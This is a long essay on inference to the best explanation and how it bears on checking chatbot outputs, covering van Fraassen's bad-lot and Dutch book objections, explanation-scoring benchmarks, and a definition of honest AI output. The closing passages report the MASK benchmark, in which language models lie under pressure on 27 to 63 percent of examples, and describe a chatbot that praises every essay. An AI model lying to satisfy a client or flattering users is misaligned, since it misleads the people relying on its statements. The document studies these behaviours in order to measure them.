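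Norton thinks that scientists reject a rival hypothesis for more ordinary reasons. Either the evidence contradicts it, or it needs further assumptions that nobody has evidence for, which he calls an evidential debt. The hypothesis that the missing paper is genuine has such a debt, because it assumes that the paper appeared somewhere the index doesn't cover. If the checker finds that the journal exists and is missing from the index, that assumption is supported and the hypothesis becomes a serious candidate again. Norton's approach is easier to apply than a list of virtues because the checker knows which facts to look for. It still only compares the hypotheses being considered, and the true one may not be among them, a problem that van Fraassen made famous.

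Lipton answered critics who wanted a definition of explanation by saying that people can use a grammar without being able to state its rules. Cabrera (2023), in an overview also called *Inference to the Best Explanation*, objects that different definitions permit different inferences. For instance, if every explanation had to cite a law of nature, astronomers could not have inferred Neptune's existence as the best explanation of Uranus's orbit. Some philosophers respond by accepting several kinds of inference, one for each kind of explanation.

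*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) replies more directly to Norton by deriving several virtues of explanations from a single model of communication. These include being relevant to what the listener wants to know and holding under a range of background conditions. If the derivation succeeds, these virtues have a common source after all. But the paper also notes that some philosophers of science have suggested that no weighting of the virtues is privileged. If they are right, a checker would still have to choose one. An explanation can also be false even if it suits its listener perfectly.

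### Whether lovely explanations are more probable

Lipton is fairly optimistic that loveliness matches judgements of likeliness, because hypotheses that explain many facts precisely tend to be well supported. But those judgements could all be wrong. He asks, "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" He answers that David Hume's sceptical argument casts the same doubt on every method of learning from experience, so loveliness is no worse off than its competitors.

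*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which is about explanations of the internal workings of AI models, uses "explanatory values" for any properties scientists prize in practice and reserves "explanatory virtues" for those that reliably indicate truth. Simplicity, for instance, might be a value without being a virtue.

Cabrera recommends examining the virtues one at a time. Fit with background knowledge raises a hypothesis's probability almost by definition. Needing fewer unsupported assumptions also raises it, because each assumption could be false. But precision, scope and mechanism make a hypothesis more informative, which tends to lower its probability. The explanation that the chatbot combined two papers is lovelier than bare invention because it gives a mechanism, and less probable for the same reason. But it also makes a risky prediction, so it gains a lot of support if the search finds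 both papers.

The history of science might show whether lovely theories tend to be true, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell claimed that no theory that unified different classes of facts as Newton's did had ever proved false, but physicists later replaced Newton's theory. Cabrera also cites the philosopher Elliott Sober's warning that people remember the elegant theories that succeeded and forget the many that scientists abandoned. Cabrera knows of no study that has counted both.

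Experiments on people give mixed results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Tania Lombrozo in which people sometimes greatly overestimated the probability of simple explanations. It also cites a 2016 study by Igor Douven in which participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to estimate probabilities more accurately.

Language models call for extra caution. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that training rewards text people find compelling, and so favours lovely explanations over likely ones. How strong this effect is remains an empirical question, but a checker who scored explanations for loveliness alone would add to it.

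### Whether explanation adds anything to probability

Even if lovely explanations tend to be probable, something other than their loveliness may guide people to them. Norton argues that Semmelweis used what John Stuart Mill called the method of difference and didn't need a theory of explanation. The method compares a case where the effect occurs with one where it doesn't and looks for the single circumstance that differs.

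Lipton anticipated this objection. The more closely loveliness matches other signs of a good hypothesis, the easier it is to credit those other signs instead. He replies that the match itself needs explaining, and that it would be unsurprising if scientists selected hypotheses for their loveliness. This reply is itself an inference to the best explanation, so it's unlikely to persuade anyone who distrusts such inferences.

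William Roche and Elliott Sober put a similar objection in terms of probability in 2013. Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and E the statement that H would explain O if both were true. They argued that

P(H | O and E) = P(H | O).

Once someone has taken an observation into account, learning that a hypothesis would explain it doesn't make the hypothesis more probable. In the citation example, the failed search raises the probability that the paper was invented from 0.2 to 5/6. Invention would explain the failed search, but that is no reason to raise the probability further, because the calculation already uses the fact that a search never finds an invented paper.

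Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied that an explanation can make a probability more resilient, meaning less likely to change when new evidence arrives. A checker who understands why a chatbot invents citations on obscure subjects has less reason to change their mind after one odd result. This may be a good reason to value explanations, but it doesn't show that the equation is false.

Nevin Climenhaga rejected the equation. He argued that in cases involving frequencies, data support a hypothesis only if there is an explanatory connection between them. Suppose a log shows that a chatbot invented more citations on Tuesdays. This is a reason to distrust next Tuesday's citations if maintenance switches off the chatbot's search tool every Tuesday, but not if the pattern is a coincidence. Someone who had seen only the log and then learned about the maintenance could reasonably raise their probability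 that the pattern will continue. So a checker may need an explanation to arrive at the right probability, though it shouldn't count that explanation twice.

Lipton came to a similar view of how his theory fits with Bayes' theorem. The theorem covers how people should revise their probabilities but not where they should start, and he suggested that explanatory considerations could supply the starting values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of a neighbour who, for no reason, already gives the best explanations even higher starting probabilities than you do. It's unclear what Lipton's advice would have the neighbour change.

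Jonathan Weisberg suggested, more specifically, that explanatory considerations could favour some ways of dividing up the possibilities over others. The division matters under one traditional rule, which gives every possibility the same starting probability. If the options are "genuine" and "invented", the missing paper's probability of being genuine starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/21 after the failed search (using the original 5 percent miss rate). If "invented" is split into "combined from real papers" and "made up entirely", the probability starts at 1/3 and falls to 1/41. Weisberg acknowledged that his proposal was incomplete.

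A more modest idea is to use explanatory considerations as a rough guide when nobody knows the probabilities. Strict Bayesians may answer that people should then skip the calculation, or wait until they have enough evidence that the starting values hardly matter. That is reasonable advice for a scientist with years to spend on a question, but a checker who has to accept or reject a citation after one failed search often can't wait, and a rough guide seems better than an arbitrary number.

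### Scoring explanations automatically

Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, turned some of these ideas into a scoring system called IBE-Eval. For questions about everyday causes and effects, each with two possible answers, a language model explained each answer in a series of if-then steps. IBE-Eval scored both explanations on several features and chose the answer with the higher weighted total. The weights came from a regression on a small set of questions with known answers.

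The models were GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now obsolete. The table shows how often each method picked the right answer, across the three models and two sets of questions. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Method | What it favours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A logic program can prove the conclusion from the premise and the explanation | 51–55% |
| Parsimony (depth) | The proof needs fewer steps | 53–67% |
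| Parsimony (drift) | The explanation introduces fewer new nouns | 57–67% |
| Coherence | Each "if" strongly supports its "then", according to another model | 56–66% |
| Uncertainty | The explanation contains less hedging | 56–70% |
| IBE-Eval | All of these combined | 70–77% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | The explanation that GPT-3.5 prefers | 43–63% |
| Human judges | The explanation that people prefer | 90–100% |

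"Consistency" and "coherence" have special meanings here. An explanation is consistent if, together with the premise, it entails the conclusion, which is close to the basic requirement for a hypothesis. Testing for consistency did barely better than guessing, because the models could write valid explanations for wrong answers about as easily as for right ones. This is direct evidence that some explanation can nearly always be found, and that finding one is little reason to think the answer is true. Newer models are probably even better at defending a wrong answer.

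The other features did better because the models needed more steps and more new concepts to defend wrong answers. The models also hedged more when defending them. Hedging is closer to a direct sign of how likely the model's text makes an answer sound, and isn't one of Lipton's virtues. Without it, the other features together still reached 68 to 73 percent. But a developer who trained a model to score well could easily remove the hedges, and the score would lose one of its best signals.

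IBE-Eval's scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with human judgements, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5 as a judge, although the human judges were the researchers. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not check whether an explanation's factual claims are true. They also left out virtues such as unification because these are hard to compute.

Later studies have mostly tested whether models can find the right explanation, without scoring its virtues. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gave 120 people pairs of explanations for what happened between the beginning and end of a short story. It recorded their accuracy and reaction times to compare with models. The stories came from ART, an older dataset that is also part of a much larger benchmark.

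*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, on 27 datasets. On ART, accuracy averaged 84.5 percent when a model chose between explanations and 38.2 percent when it had to write one. On e-CARE, one of the two datasets in the IBE-Eval study, the figures were 82.8 and 47.5 percent. Some of this gap may come from the marking, since another model compared each written explanation with a reference answer and might have rejected a good alternative.

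Choosing well doesn't seem to require writing an explanation. Jev, a commercial system that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text, scored 88 percent on e-CARE. On long detective stories, it scored only 36 percent, while the best language model scored 73.3 percent.

Salimi and colleagues also looked at the reasoning that language models wrote before answering. From the first steps, unresolved contradictions were more common in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. This supports treating incoherence as a warning sign, even though coherence is a poor way to choose between finished explanations.

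In another test, the models had to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks as evidence arrived over four to six turns. They gave the same name at every turn in 78.5 percent of 400 trials, and moved from a wrong name to the right one in only seven trials. The researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to a minimum where they couldn't switch it off. The results may therefore understate how well the same models revise an explanation with their reasoning fully on.

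### The appearance of abduction

A model may produce a good explanation without having compared it with others. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues argue that language models only appear to reason abductively. Models learn to reproduce the form of the many explanations in people's writing without checking whether those explanations are true.

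In an example from Floridi and colleagues, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model's answer gives a weak battery and thick engine oil as possible causes, then names the battery as the most likely "based on your description". But the only detail the user gave was the cold. The model has reproduced the way a mechanic might end such an answer. Floridi and colleagues add that models tend to offer an explanation even when a careful person would ask for more information.

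They answer five objections:

- **Models have no beliefs, so comparing them with human reasoners is misguided.** They reply that they are drawing an analogy with the structure of the output, which resembles abduction because the models learned from human explanations.
- **Models sometimes beat people on reasoning tests.** They reply that the models may have learned from similar problems, and that small changes to a problem can make them fail.
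- **Abduction needs an understanding of causes, which models lack.** They reply that text contains so many statements about causes that a model can often imitate causal reasoning.
- **Many outputs are too poor to resemble good explanations.** They accept this for weaker models and bad prompts, but say that the resemblance grows as models improve.
- **The argument covers only models that predict tokens.** They reply that GPT-5.1 was still such a model, hidden reasoning included, and that having to add a separate engine for abduction would confirm their point.

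The reply about reasoning tests is the least convincing. It attributes success to training data and failure to a lack of reasoning, so neither result could count against it. Changing the problems is a fair way to test the claim, but the studies cited used older models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. People also do worse on unfamiliar problems.

Floridi and colleagues' claim that models can't check explanations is more plausible for a model on its own than for a finished product. They accept that search engines and other tools can supply the missing checks. But to a user, a report of a real check can look the same as a report of the made-up simulations in Filbry and colleagues' protein experiments. A checker therefore needs a record of what the system did, because the phrase "the most likely explanation" is no evidence that the system compared that explanation with any others.

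## Van Fraassen's objections to trusting the best explanation

Even a system that really compared explanations could compare only the ones it had thought of. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen used this limit to object to inference to the best explanation (IBE). The book also contains a betting argument against raising a hypothesis's probability because it explains well. Both arguments are a problem for the stricter version of the requirement, which relies on the best explanation.

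### The best of a bad lot

The argument about unconsidered explanations can be set out like this:

1. People who infer to the best explanation choose from the hypotheses that someone has thought of.
2. A comparison can show that one of these is more likely to be true than the others.
3. To believe a hypothesis is at least to think it more likely true than false.
4. The winner can meet that standard only if the truth is more likely than not to be among the hypotheses compared.
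5. The comparison gives no reason to think that it is.

So nobody should believe an explanation only because it is better than the others considered, since it may be, in van Fraassen's phrase, "the best of a bad lot".

Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts an example of van Fraassen's. You hear scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and your cheese disappears. You think of three explanations: someone is playing an elaborate prank, you are both hallucinating and losing your memory, or the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but it's still very improbable, because the likely explanation is mice, which you haven't thought of.

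The argument grants that scientists can rank their candidate hypotheses very reliably, as Lipton (1993) stresses in *Is the Best Good Enough?*. Believing the top-ranked hypothesis would still be like believing that Jones will win the Olympics when all you know is that he is the fastest miler in Britain. If there is a 40 percent chance that the truth is among the candidates, no ranking can justify giving the top one a probability above 40 percent.

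Stathis Psillos, who defends IBE, took van Fraassen to mean that the truth is probably missing from the list. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen himself, reply in *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997) that he only has to ask for a reason to think the truth is on the list.

### Whether people tend to think of the truth

One possible reason to trust the best explanation is that people are predisposed to think of true hypotheses, an assumption van Fraassen calls privilege. He finds it implausible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees, since people rarely consider every potential explanation.

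Psillos suggests that privilege has a less mysterious source in scientists' background knowledge, which rules out most hypotheses before they compare any. For instance, the two hypotheses Augustin Fresnel was choosing between about how light waves propagate both assumed the wave theory of light. If the background is true, Psillos argues, the few hypotheses that fit it make a good lot.

Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, objects that the background theories were once candidates too. Scientists chose them from a list that older background theories had narrowed down, and the truth may have been missing from any of these earlier lists. Good hypotheses also sometimes contradict the background. Einstein's light quanta, for example, clashed with the wave theory that had guided Fresnel. Ladyman and colleagues add that the best-known arguments for the truth of accepted theories rely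 on IBE.

Psillos also argued that van Fraassen needs some privilege himself. Van Fraassen thinks science aims only for theories that are right about everything observable, but a scientist with that aim must still hope that one such theory is on the list. Ladyman and colleagues answer that many different theories could be right about everything observable but only one can be true, so hoping to have found one of the many assumes far less than hoping to have found the true one.

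I think Psillos's reply works better for mice than for light waves. People have often looked behind the skirting board and found a mouse, so they have a record, independent of IBE, of what causes such noises. When people regularly discover the answers to a kind of question by other means, they can check how often the truth was among their first guesses.

### Whether good ranking needs true theories

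Lipton tried to show that the argument undermines itself. Scientists rank new theories with the help of theories they already accept, which affect how they interpret their instruments and how plausible a new theory seems. If these background theories were mostly false, they would distort the ranking, so scientists who rank reliably must have background theories that are mostly true, at least approximately. But scientists arrived at those theories by thinking of candidates and ranking them, so the candidates must often have included the truth.

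According to Dellsén, this argument uses "reliable" to mean both that a ranking reliably matches the evidence and that it reliably matches the truth. Before the 1950s, the evidence arguably favoured fixed continents over Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, so geologists who preferred fixed continents were following the evidence even though they were wrong. Van Fraassen grants only that scientists can match the evidence, which they could do even if their background theories were false. They would need true background theories to match the truth, and a sceptic has no reason to grant that they can match it.

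Iranzo adds that scientists often have only two serious candidates. Someone guessing would rank two candidates correctly half the time, so a correct ranking is weak evidence for the theories behind it.

Lipton also proposed comparing a theory with its own negation. One of the two must be true, so they can't be a bad lot. Dellsén replies with the case of someone who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "Someone broke in" explains all of this and "nobody broke in" explains none of it. But any explanation would beat its negation by that test, including the explanation that the cheese came to life.

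Another defence of IBE is that deduction also gives bad results when people start from bad premises. Dellsén answers that deduction never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and that good non-deductive reasoning should at least make its conclusion probable. In the mouse example, you did hear the noises and the prank is the best explanation you have considered, so both premises are true, but the conclusion is still improbable.

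### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Van Fraassen went further and argued that the best explanation is probably false. For any theory that explains the evidence well, there are probably infinitely many rivals that nobody has thought of and that explain the evidence at least as well. Because all these theories contradict one another, at most one can be true. If a theory had 99 such rivals and nothing favoured any of the 100 theories over the others, its probability could be no higher than 1 percent.

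Ladyman and colleagues concede that van Fraassen seems to overstate his case, because he doesn't argue that the rivals exist. They instead claim that the mere possibility of equally good rivals makes the inference unwarranted. They also give a real example from physics, where David Bohm's mechanics makes the same predictions as elementary quantum mechanics, though they accept that physics may be unusual in this respect.

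The weak step is assuming that equally good explanations are equally probable. In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) discusses two people who pick and eat mushrooms and become ill a few hours later. CIA agents poisoning their wine would explain the illness as well as poisonous mushrooms would, but it's far less likely. A million rival explanations like this could together have less than 1 percent of the probability.

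But defenders of IBE can't freely use this answer, because it assumes that people can tell which explanations are probable without asking how well they explain. Gijsbers uses the example to argue that people infer that the mushrooms are the cause because they are the most likely one, and that the quality of the explanation plays no part.

### Weaker rules

Gijsbers reports a consensus that the plain rule of inferring whatever best explains the evidence is invalid. Lipton and Psillos accept this too. Besides the bad lot problem, the rule has trouble when the best explanation is only slightly better than the next, and when an event has no explanation. Nothing may explain why a radioactive atom decayed at one moment rather than another, but people can still invent hidden causes, and under the rule they should believe the best one.

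To repair the inference, Lipton and Alan Musgrave proposed that people infer the best explanation only if it is also good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has supplied a criterion for "good enough". Theo Kuipers instead weakened the conclusion, so that people infer only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the other candidates. This doesn't assume that the truth is among the candidates.

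Kuipers's rule is safe, but it doesn't help with many practical decisions. In Lipton's example, a doctor considering a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it's more likely to work than any other drug. A checker deciding whether to accept a chatbot's statement has the same problem, since a statement can be the best of several candidates and still be too unlikely to accept.

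### A bonus for the best explanation

Van Fraassen also considered a version of IBE that works with probabilities and never infers that a hypothesis is true. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* describes its simplest form. After seeing some evidence, people update their probabilities by Bayes' theorem. They then add a bonus to the probability of the best explanation and lower the others so that the total is still 1.

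His objection uses an argument that David Lewis presented in a seminar in the 1970s. Lewis's Dutch book exploits the way someone plans to change their credences, unlike the Dutch books described earlier, which exploit credences that conflict at one time. Suppose a coin has a 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 chance of landing heads, and a forecaster considers these equally likely. The coin lands heads once. The best explanation is that the chance is 0.75, because that made heads most likely, so the forecaster adds 0.1 to the probability of that hypothesis and divides all three probabilities by 1.1 so they sum to 1.

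| | Before the toss | After one head, by Bayes | After one head, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.25 coin | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.152 |
| The 0.5 coin | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.303 |
| The 0.75 coin | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.545 |
| Heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.598 |

A trader who knows the forecaster's rule can now make three trades at prices the forecaster considers fair:

1. Before the first toss, the trader buys a share that pays 1 if both tosses land heads. Its price is the average of 0.25², 0.5² and 0.75², which is 0.2917.
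2. Also before the first toss, the trader makes a side bet by buying 0.5985 of a share in tails on that toss. At 0.5 per share, this costs 0.2992.
3. If the first toss lands heads, the trader sells the forecaster a share in heads on the second toss for 0.5985.

The trader spends 0.5909 before the first toss. If it lands tails, the side bet pays 0.5985. If it lands heads, the trader gets 0.5985 from the sale. The trader has then bought one share and sold another that both pay 1 if the second toss lands heads, so their payouts cancel. Either way the trader keeps about 0.0076. A forecaster who followed Bayes' theorem would pay only 0.5833 for the last share, and a trader who adjusted the side bet to match would break even.

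Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, sets out a version of the rule from Igor Douven, its main defender. Douven multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability it gives the evidence, adds the bonus to the best explanation's product, and only then rescales the results to sum to 1. The same 0.1 bonus then has a larger effect, raising the chance of another head to 0.611 and the trader's profit to about 0.014.

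The trader has to know before the first toss what the forecaster will do after it. This fits van Fraassen's objection, which is to following inference to the best explanation (IBE) as a rule. Ladyman and colleagues quote him as saying that it isn't irrational to come to believe something because it explains well, but it is irrational to make a rule of doing so.

### Whether the bonus is worth the loss

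Douven was one of van Fraassen's co-authors in 1997, but he disagreed with him about the Dutch book. In *Inference to the Best Explanation is Coherent* (1998), Douven argued that people can infer to the best explanation without exposing themselves to the loss. One way is to choose different starting probabilities so that Bayes' theorem gives the results the bonus rule would have given.

Pettigrew shows that these new starting probabilities conflict with the known chances in an example with coloured balls in an urn. The same happens with the coin. If the forecaster gives the fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, the strategy requires a credence of 78 percent that the 0.75 coin will land heads. Pettigrew also points out that someone who switches to new starting probabilities without any new evidence can lose money to a Dutch book for that reason alone.

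Douven's other reply is that a rule may be worth having even if a clever trader could exploit it, since few people meet such a trader. He simulated a coin with eleven possible biases (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1) and counted a rule as having settled on a bias once it gave that bias a probability of 90 percent. According to a review of his book *The Art of Abduction* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the bonus rule typically settled on a bias faster than Bayes' theorem but made more mistakes. Douven argues that speed is sometimes worth the extra errors, for instance to a researcher who wants to announce a new treatment before a competitor does.

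The review objects that the bonus rule may be no more than Bayes' theorem with a lower threshold. In the coin example, if the forecaster adds 0.1 to the leading hypothesis's probability once, after all the tosses so far, and divides by 1.1, the result reaches 90 percent exactly when Bayes' theorem gives 89 percent. A Bayesian who wanted to decide sooner could therefore act at 89 percent. The review also doubts that the simulation concerns explanation at all, since the eleven hypotheses differ only in how well they fit the tosses, which Bayes' theorem already takes into account.

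Pettigrew adds that a bad rule can easily be fast. Someone could wait for ten draws from an urn of ten balls, become certain that the urn has exactly the mix of colours they drew, and never change their mind. Whenever this rule leads them to the truth, it does so by the tenth draw.

Douven found that after 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 draws, the bonus rule was more likely than Bayes' theorem to give the more accurate probabilities. But its wins were small, and its losses were large enough that Bayes' theorem did better in expectation. Pettigrew compares this to a treatment with three equally likely outcomes, two slight improvements and one disaster. It would be unreasonable to give patients this treatment, even though most of them would benefit.

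Pettigrew credits Peter Brown with a theorem that, judged by a person's starting probabilities, updating by Bayes' theorem can always be expected to lead to decisions at least as good as any other rule would. If those starting probabilities are badly wrong, however, another rule might do better in practice. De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025), in *Assessing Inference to the Best Explanation Posteriors*, found that explanation-based methods usually outperformed the Bayesian one at estimating economic models, though this depended on the circumstances and the measure of performance.

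The Dutch book argument therefore rules out less than van Fraassen hoped. It's a good reason not to count an explanation's fit with the evidence twice. A checker could easily make this mistake by asking a model for probabilities and then giving extra points to the answer with the best explanation. But the argument doesn't rule out using explanatory considerations to set starting probabilities, as Lipton suggested.

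### When a model supplies the explanations

Suppose an engineer asks a language model why a website went down, and the model lists some possible causes and picks one. The probability that its choice is correct is

P(the true cause is on the list) × P(the model picks it, if it is on the list).

Having a second model judge the list can improve only the choice among the listed causes, unless the judge may add its own. Whether the true cause is on the list depends on what the first model learned in training, what the engineer told it, and how many different causes it wrote down. If the outage happened because a contractor unplugged a server and nobody mentioned the contractor, even an excellent judge will probably choose from a bad lot.

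Multiple-choice tests don't reveal this problem because the right answer is on the list. This may partly explain the gap in *AbductionBench* between scores for choosing an explanation and scores for writing one. A high score for choosing is little evidence that a model would have thought of the answer itself. The benchmark's cyberattack test suggests that more evidence doesn't reliably fix a bad start, at least for models using little built-in reasoning.

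Asking for more explanations helps only if the later ones can include a true cause that the earlier ones missed. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of naming the true cause of an outage each time an engineer asks. If this chance is the same for every outage and each attempt is independent, ten attempts will include the true cause 89 percent of the time. But suppose the chance is 40 percent for half of all outages and zero for the other half. The average is still 20 percent, but ten attempts will include the true cause only about 50 percent of the time, and a hundred would do hardly any better. To find the causes of the other outages, the engineer has to change something, for example by supplying new logs, asking the model to assume that all its previous answers were wrong, or consulting a colleague. Using a different model may help less than expected if it was trained on much the same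 text.

The engineer could also add "none of these" to the list, which guarantees that one of the options is true. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this option makes no definite predictions and so ranks very low as an explanation. A judge that picks the best explanation would almost never choose it, even when it's true. The option is useful only if the judge gives it a probability instead of scoring it as an explanation.

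Suppose the model gives the most probable cause on its list a probability of 60 percent, assuming the list is complete. If the probability that the true cause is unlisted is u, the 60 percent falls to 0.6 × (1 − u), which is above one half only if u is less than 1/6. The model can't calculate u from the evidence in the usual way, because nobody knows how likely an unspecified cause was to produce that evidence.

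But the engineer can estimate u from experience, which gives van Fraassen part of the reason he asked for. The engineer could take 100 past outages whose causes are now known, show the model only what people knew at the time, and count how often the true cause appears on its list. If it appears 90 times, 10 percent is a reasonable first estimate of u for similar outages. The estimate will be too low if the model's training data described those outages. It will also be too low because the sample leaves out outages that nobody could explain, and those are probably the ones where the list most often omits the true cause.

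With u at 10 percent, the favourite's probability is 54 percent. That may be enough to decide what to check first, but not to rebuild the server, and a system that needs 90 percent confidence should abstain. Abstaining puts Lipton's "good enough" condition into practice, using a probability in place of the missing criterion for a good explanation.

The permissive version of the requirement avoids the bad-lot objection when it passes a statement, because one coherent hypothesis is enough and hypotheses nobody has thought of can't overturn the result. For the same reason, it can't choose between causes, and would pass both "A contractor unplugged the server" and "the server overheated".

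The bad lot problem also arises when a checker wants to reject a statement. Failing to think of a hypothesis that would make the statement true doesn't show that none exists, just as failing to think of mice doesn't show that there are no mice. The checker needs a contradiction that holds in every possible state, like the one between the two train times. If someone rejects an output because no cause on a fixed list explains it, they are assuming that the list is complete.

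## Explaining why a system said something

A checker could look for the reason a speaker made a statement, rather than for a hypothesis that would make the statement true. The reason matters more for judging honesty, because an honest speaker and a liar can say the same words.

### Trusting other people's word

Suppose a stranger says that the last train to Leeds leaves at 23:10. On Adler's view, you can normally infer that the stranger believes this for responsible reasons, such as having read the departure board. Lipton proposed a similar rule in *Alien Abduction* (2007), on which people believe what someone tells them when its truth would be part of the best explanation of why the person said it. The stranger said 23:10 because the board showed that time, and the board showed it because the train leaves then. If a man says that aliens abducted him, a vivid dream explains the remark better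 than an abduction would, so his listeners can accept that he is sincere without believing what he says.

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker argued in 1994 that hearers shouldn't trust speakers automatically and should keep watching for signs of insincerity or incompetence. An insincere speaker doesn't believe what they say, while an incompetent one believes it for bad reasons, so an honest speaker can still be incompetent. People reveal both problems through small signs, such as a hesitation or a vague answer to a follow-up question, but a chatbot can write an invented departure time as fluently as a correct one.

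### A definition that depends on the real explanation

These accounts suggest a way to turn the requirement into a definition of honesty. An output is honest if part of the true explanation for it is that the speaker believed it.

The possible-world reporter fails this test. It says that the diamond is on its pedestal because a random draw picked a world where it is, although the system has information that a thief took it. The historian who admits in a preface that the book must contain mistakes passes, because belief explains both the preface and the book's claims. Requiring coherence would wrongly accept the reporter's answer and reject the historian's book.

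The definition is also stricter than the one in *Truthful AI*, under which a system is honest if it states only what it believes. Suppose a chatbot praises every essay, and one essay is good. The chatbot may well believe its praise of that essay, but it would have said the same about a bad one, so the belief doesn't explain the praise.

Belief has several rivals as an explanation. The table applies them to a chatbot that says the last train leaves at 23:10.

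| Why the chatbot said 23:10 | Does it believe it? | Is the answer honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence: it read the current timetable | Yes | Yes |
| Error: it read last year's timetable and took it for the current one | Yes | Yes, even if it's false |
| Lying: it read that the last train is at 23:42, but the station wants people to leave early | No | No |
| Imitation: people in its training text often wrote 23:10 after similar words | Not necessarily | No |
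| Guessing: several times seemed equally likely and the software drew this one | No | Only if it said it was guessing |

A checker can tell some of these explanations apart by changing one thing and asking again. If the chatbot is given a timetable that ends at 22:50 and still says 23:10, imitation becomes more likely. If it gives a different time on every attempt, it was probably guessing.

Such tests show what the chatbot would have said if it had believed something else, which is good but not conclusive evidence of why it said what it did. A witness might tell the truth because they believe it, while a gangster waits to force them to say the same words if they hesitate. The witness is honest even though they would have said the same thing without the belief.

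The checker never observes the true explanation directly and has to infer it from a list of candidates that may not include it. So the definition specifies what honesty is but doesn't guarantee that anyone can detect it.

### What counts as a model's belief

The definition is useful only if language models have something like beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues approached this by asking what a model's internal states are for, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what those states do. They argue that tracking the truth may help a language model predict words, in reply to some sceptics who say it can't have beliefs because prediction is all it does. Similarly, humans came to track the truth even though evolution selected them for reproduction.

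The usual methods for measuring people's beliefs don't apply to language models. Paying people according to the accuracy of their forecasts gives them a reason to report their real credences, but nobody can pay a language model, and it's unclear that it would care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, though that is less true now that models carry out long tasks as agents. Their alternative is a probe, a separate program that reads part of the model's internal state as the model processes a sentence. The probe receives only this internal state, not the sentence, and uses it to predict whether the model treats the sentence as true.

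They propose four standards for a pattern that a probe finds. A pattern can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it usually matches the truth on settled questions that the model should know about.
- **Coherence:** it is roughly consistent across negations, combinations and paraphrases of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** it works the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
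- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to output.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth. Earlier researchers had trained probes that identified true sentences well, but they tested them only on sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had learned some property that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

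Coherence alone doesn't pick out belief either, because other properties are also coherent. One of their examples is being true in some particular possible world, which is what the possible-world reporter's answers have in common. Another is being what most Westerners believe, which is close to what the human simulator reports. The evidence on uniformity was unfavourable, since researchers had found that the pattern for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

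Use matters most for the definition of honesty, because a pattern that has no effect on an output can't explain it. Researchers can test for use by altering the pattern and seeing what changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical example, a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Researchers then shift its internal state so that it treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends holding up a newspaper, it was probably using the belief. A general test is harder to design, because true beliefs help a model deceive people as well as inform them.

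Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has a representation that meets all four standards. If none does, no model's output is either honest or a lie under the definition.

### Comparing statements with beliefs

A simpler method treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used this to measure lying, which they define as making a statement that differs from one's belief in order to make someone else believe it. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. For a yes-or-no fact, the test works as follows:

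1. The researchers put the model in a realistic situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as writing a press statement for an embarrassed client.
2. They ask it about the same fact three times without any pressure, then ask two related questions.
3. If these neutral answers agree with one another, they count as the model's belief. If they don't, the model has no belief on the matter.
4. A second language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the answer under pressure with the belief.

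The researchers built the intent to mislead into the situations and didn't check for it separately. They also excluded prompts that offered new evidence for the falsehood, since that evidence might have changed the model's belief.

Among the ten models in the main results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on the smallest share of examples (27 percent) and Grok 2 on the largest (63 percent). Many responses were evasive, so no model plainly stated its belief under pressure in more than 46 percent of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power knew more of the facts (rank correlation 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60), a combination the definitions allow.

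Ren and colleagues compared the automatic labels with labels that people assigned by hand to 150 examples, and the two agreed 86.4 percent of the time. As a second check, they asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its previous answer was true. Its replies matched the benchmark's result in 83.6 percent of clear cases.

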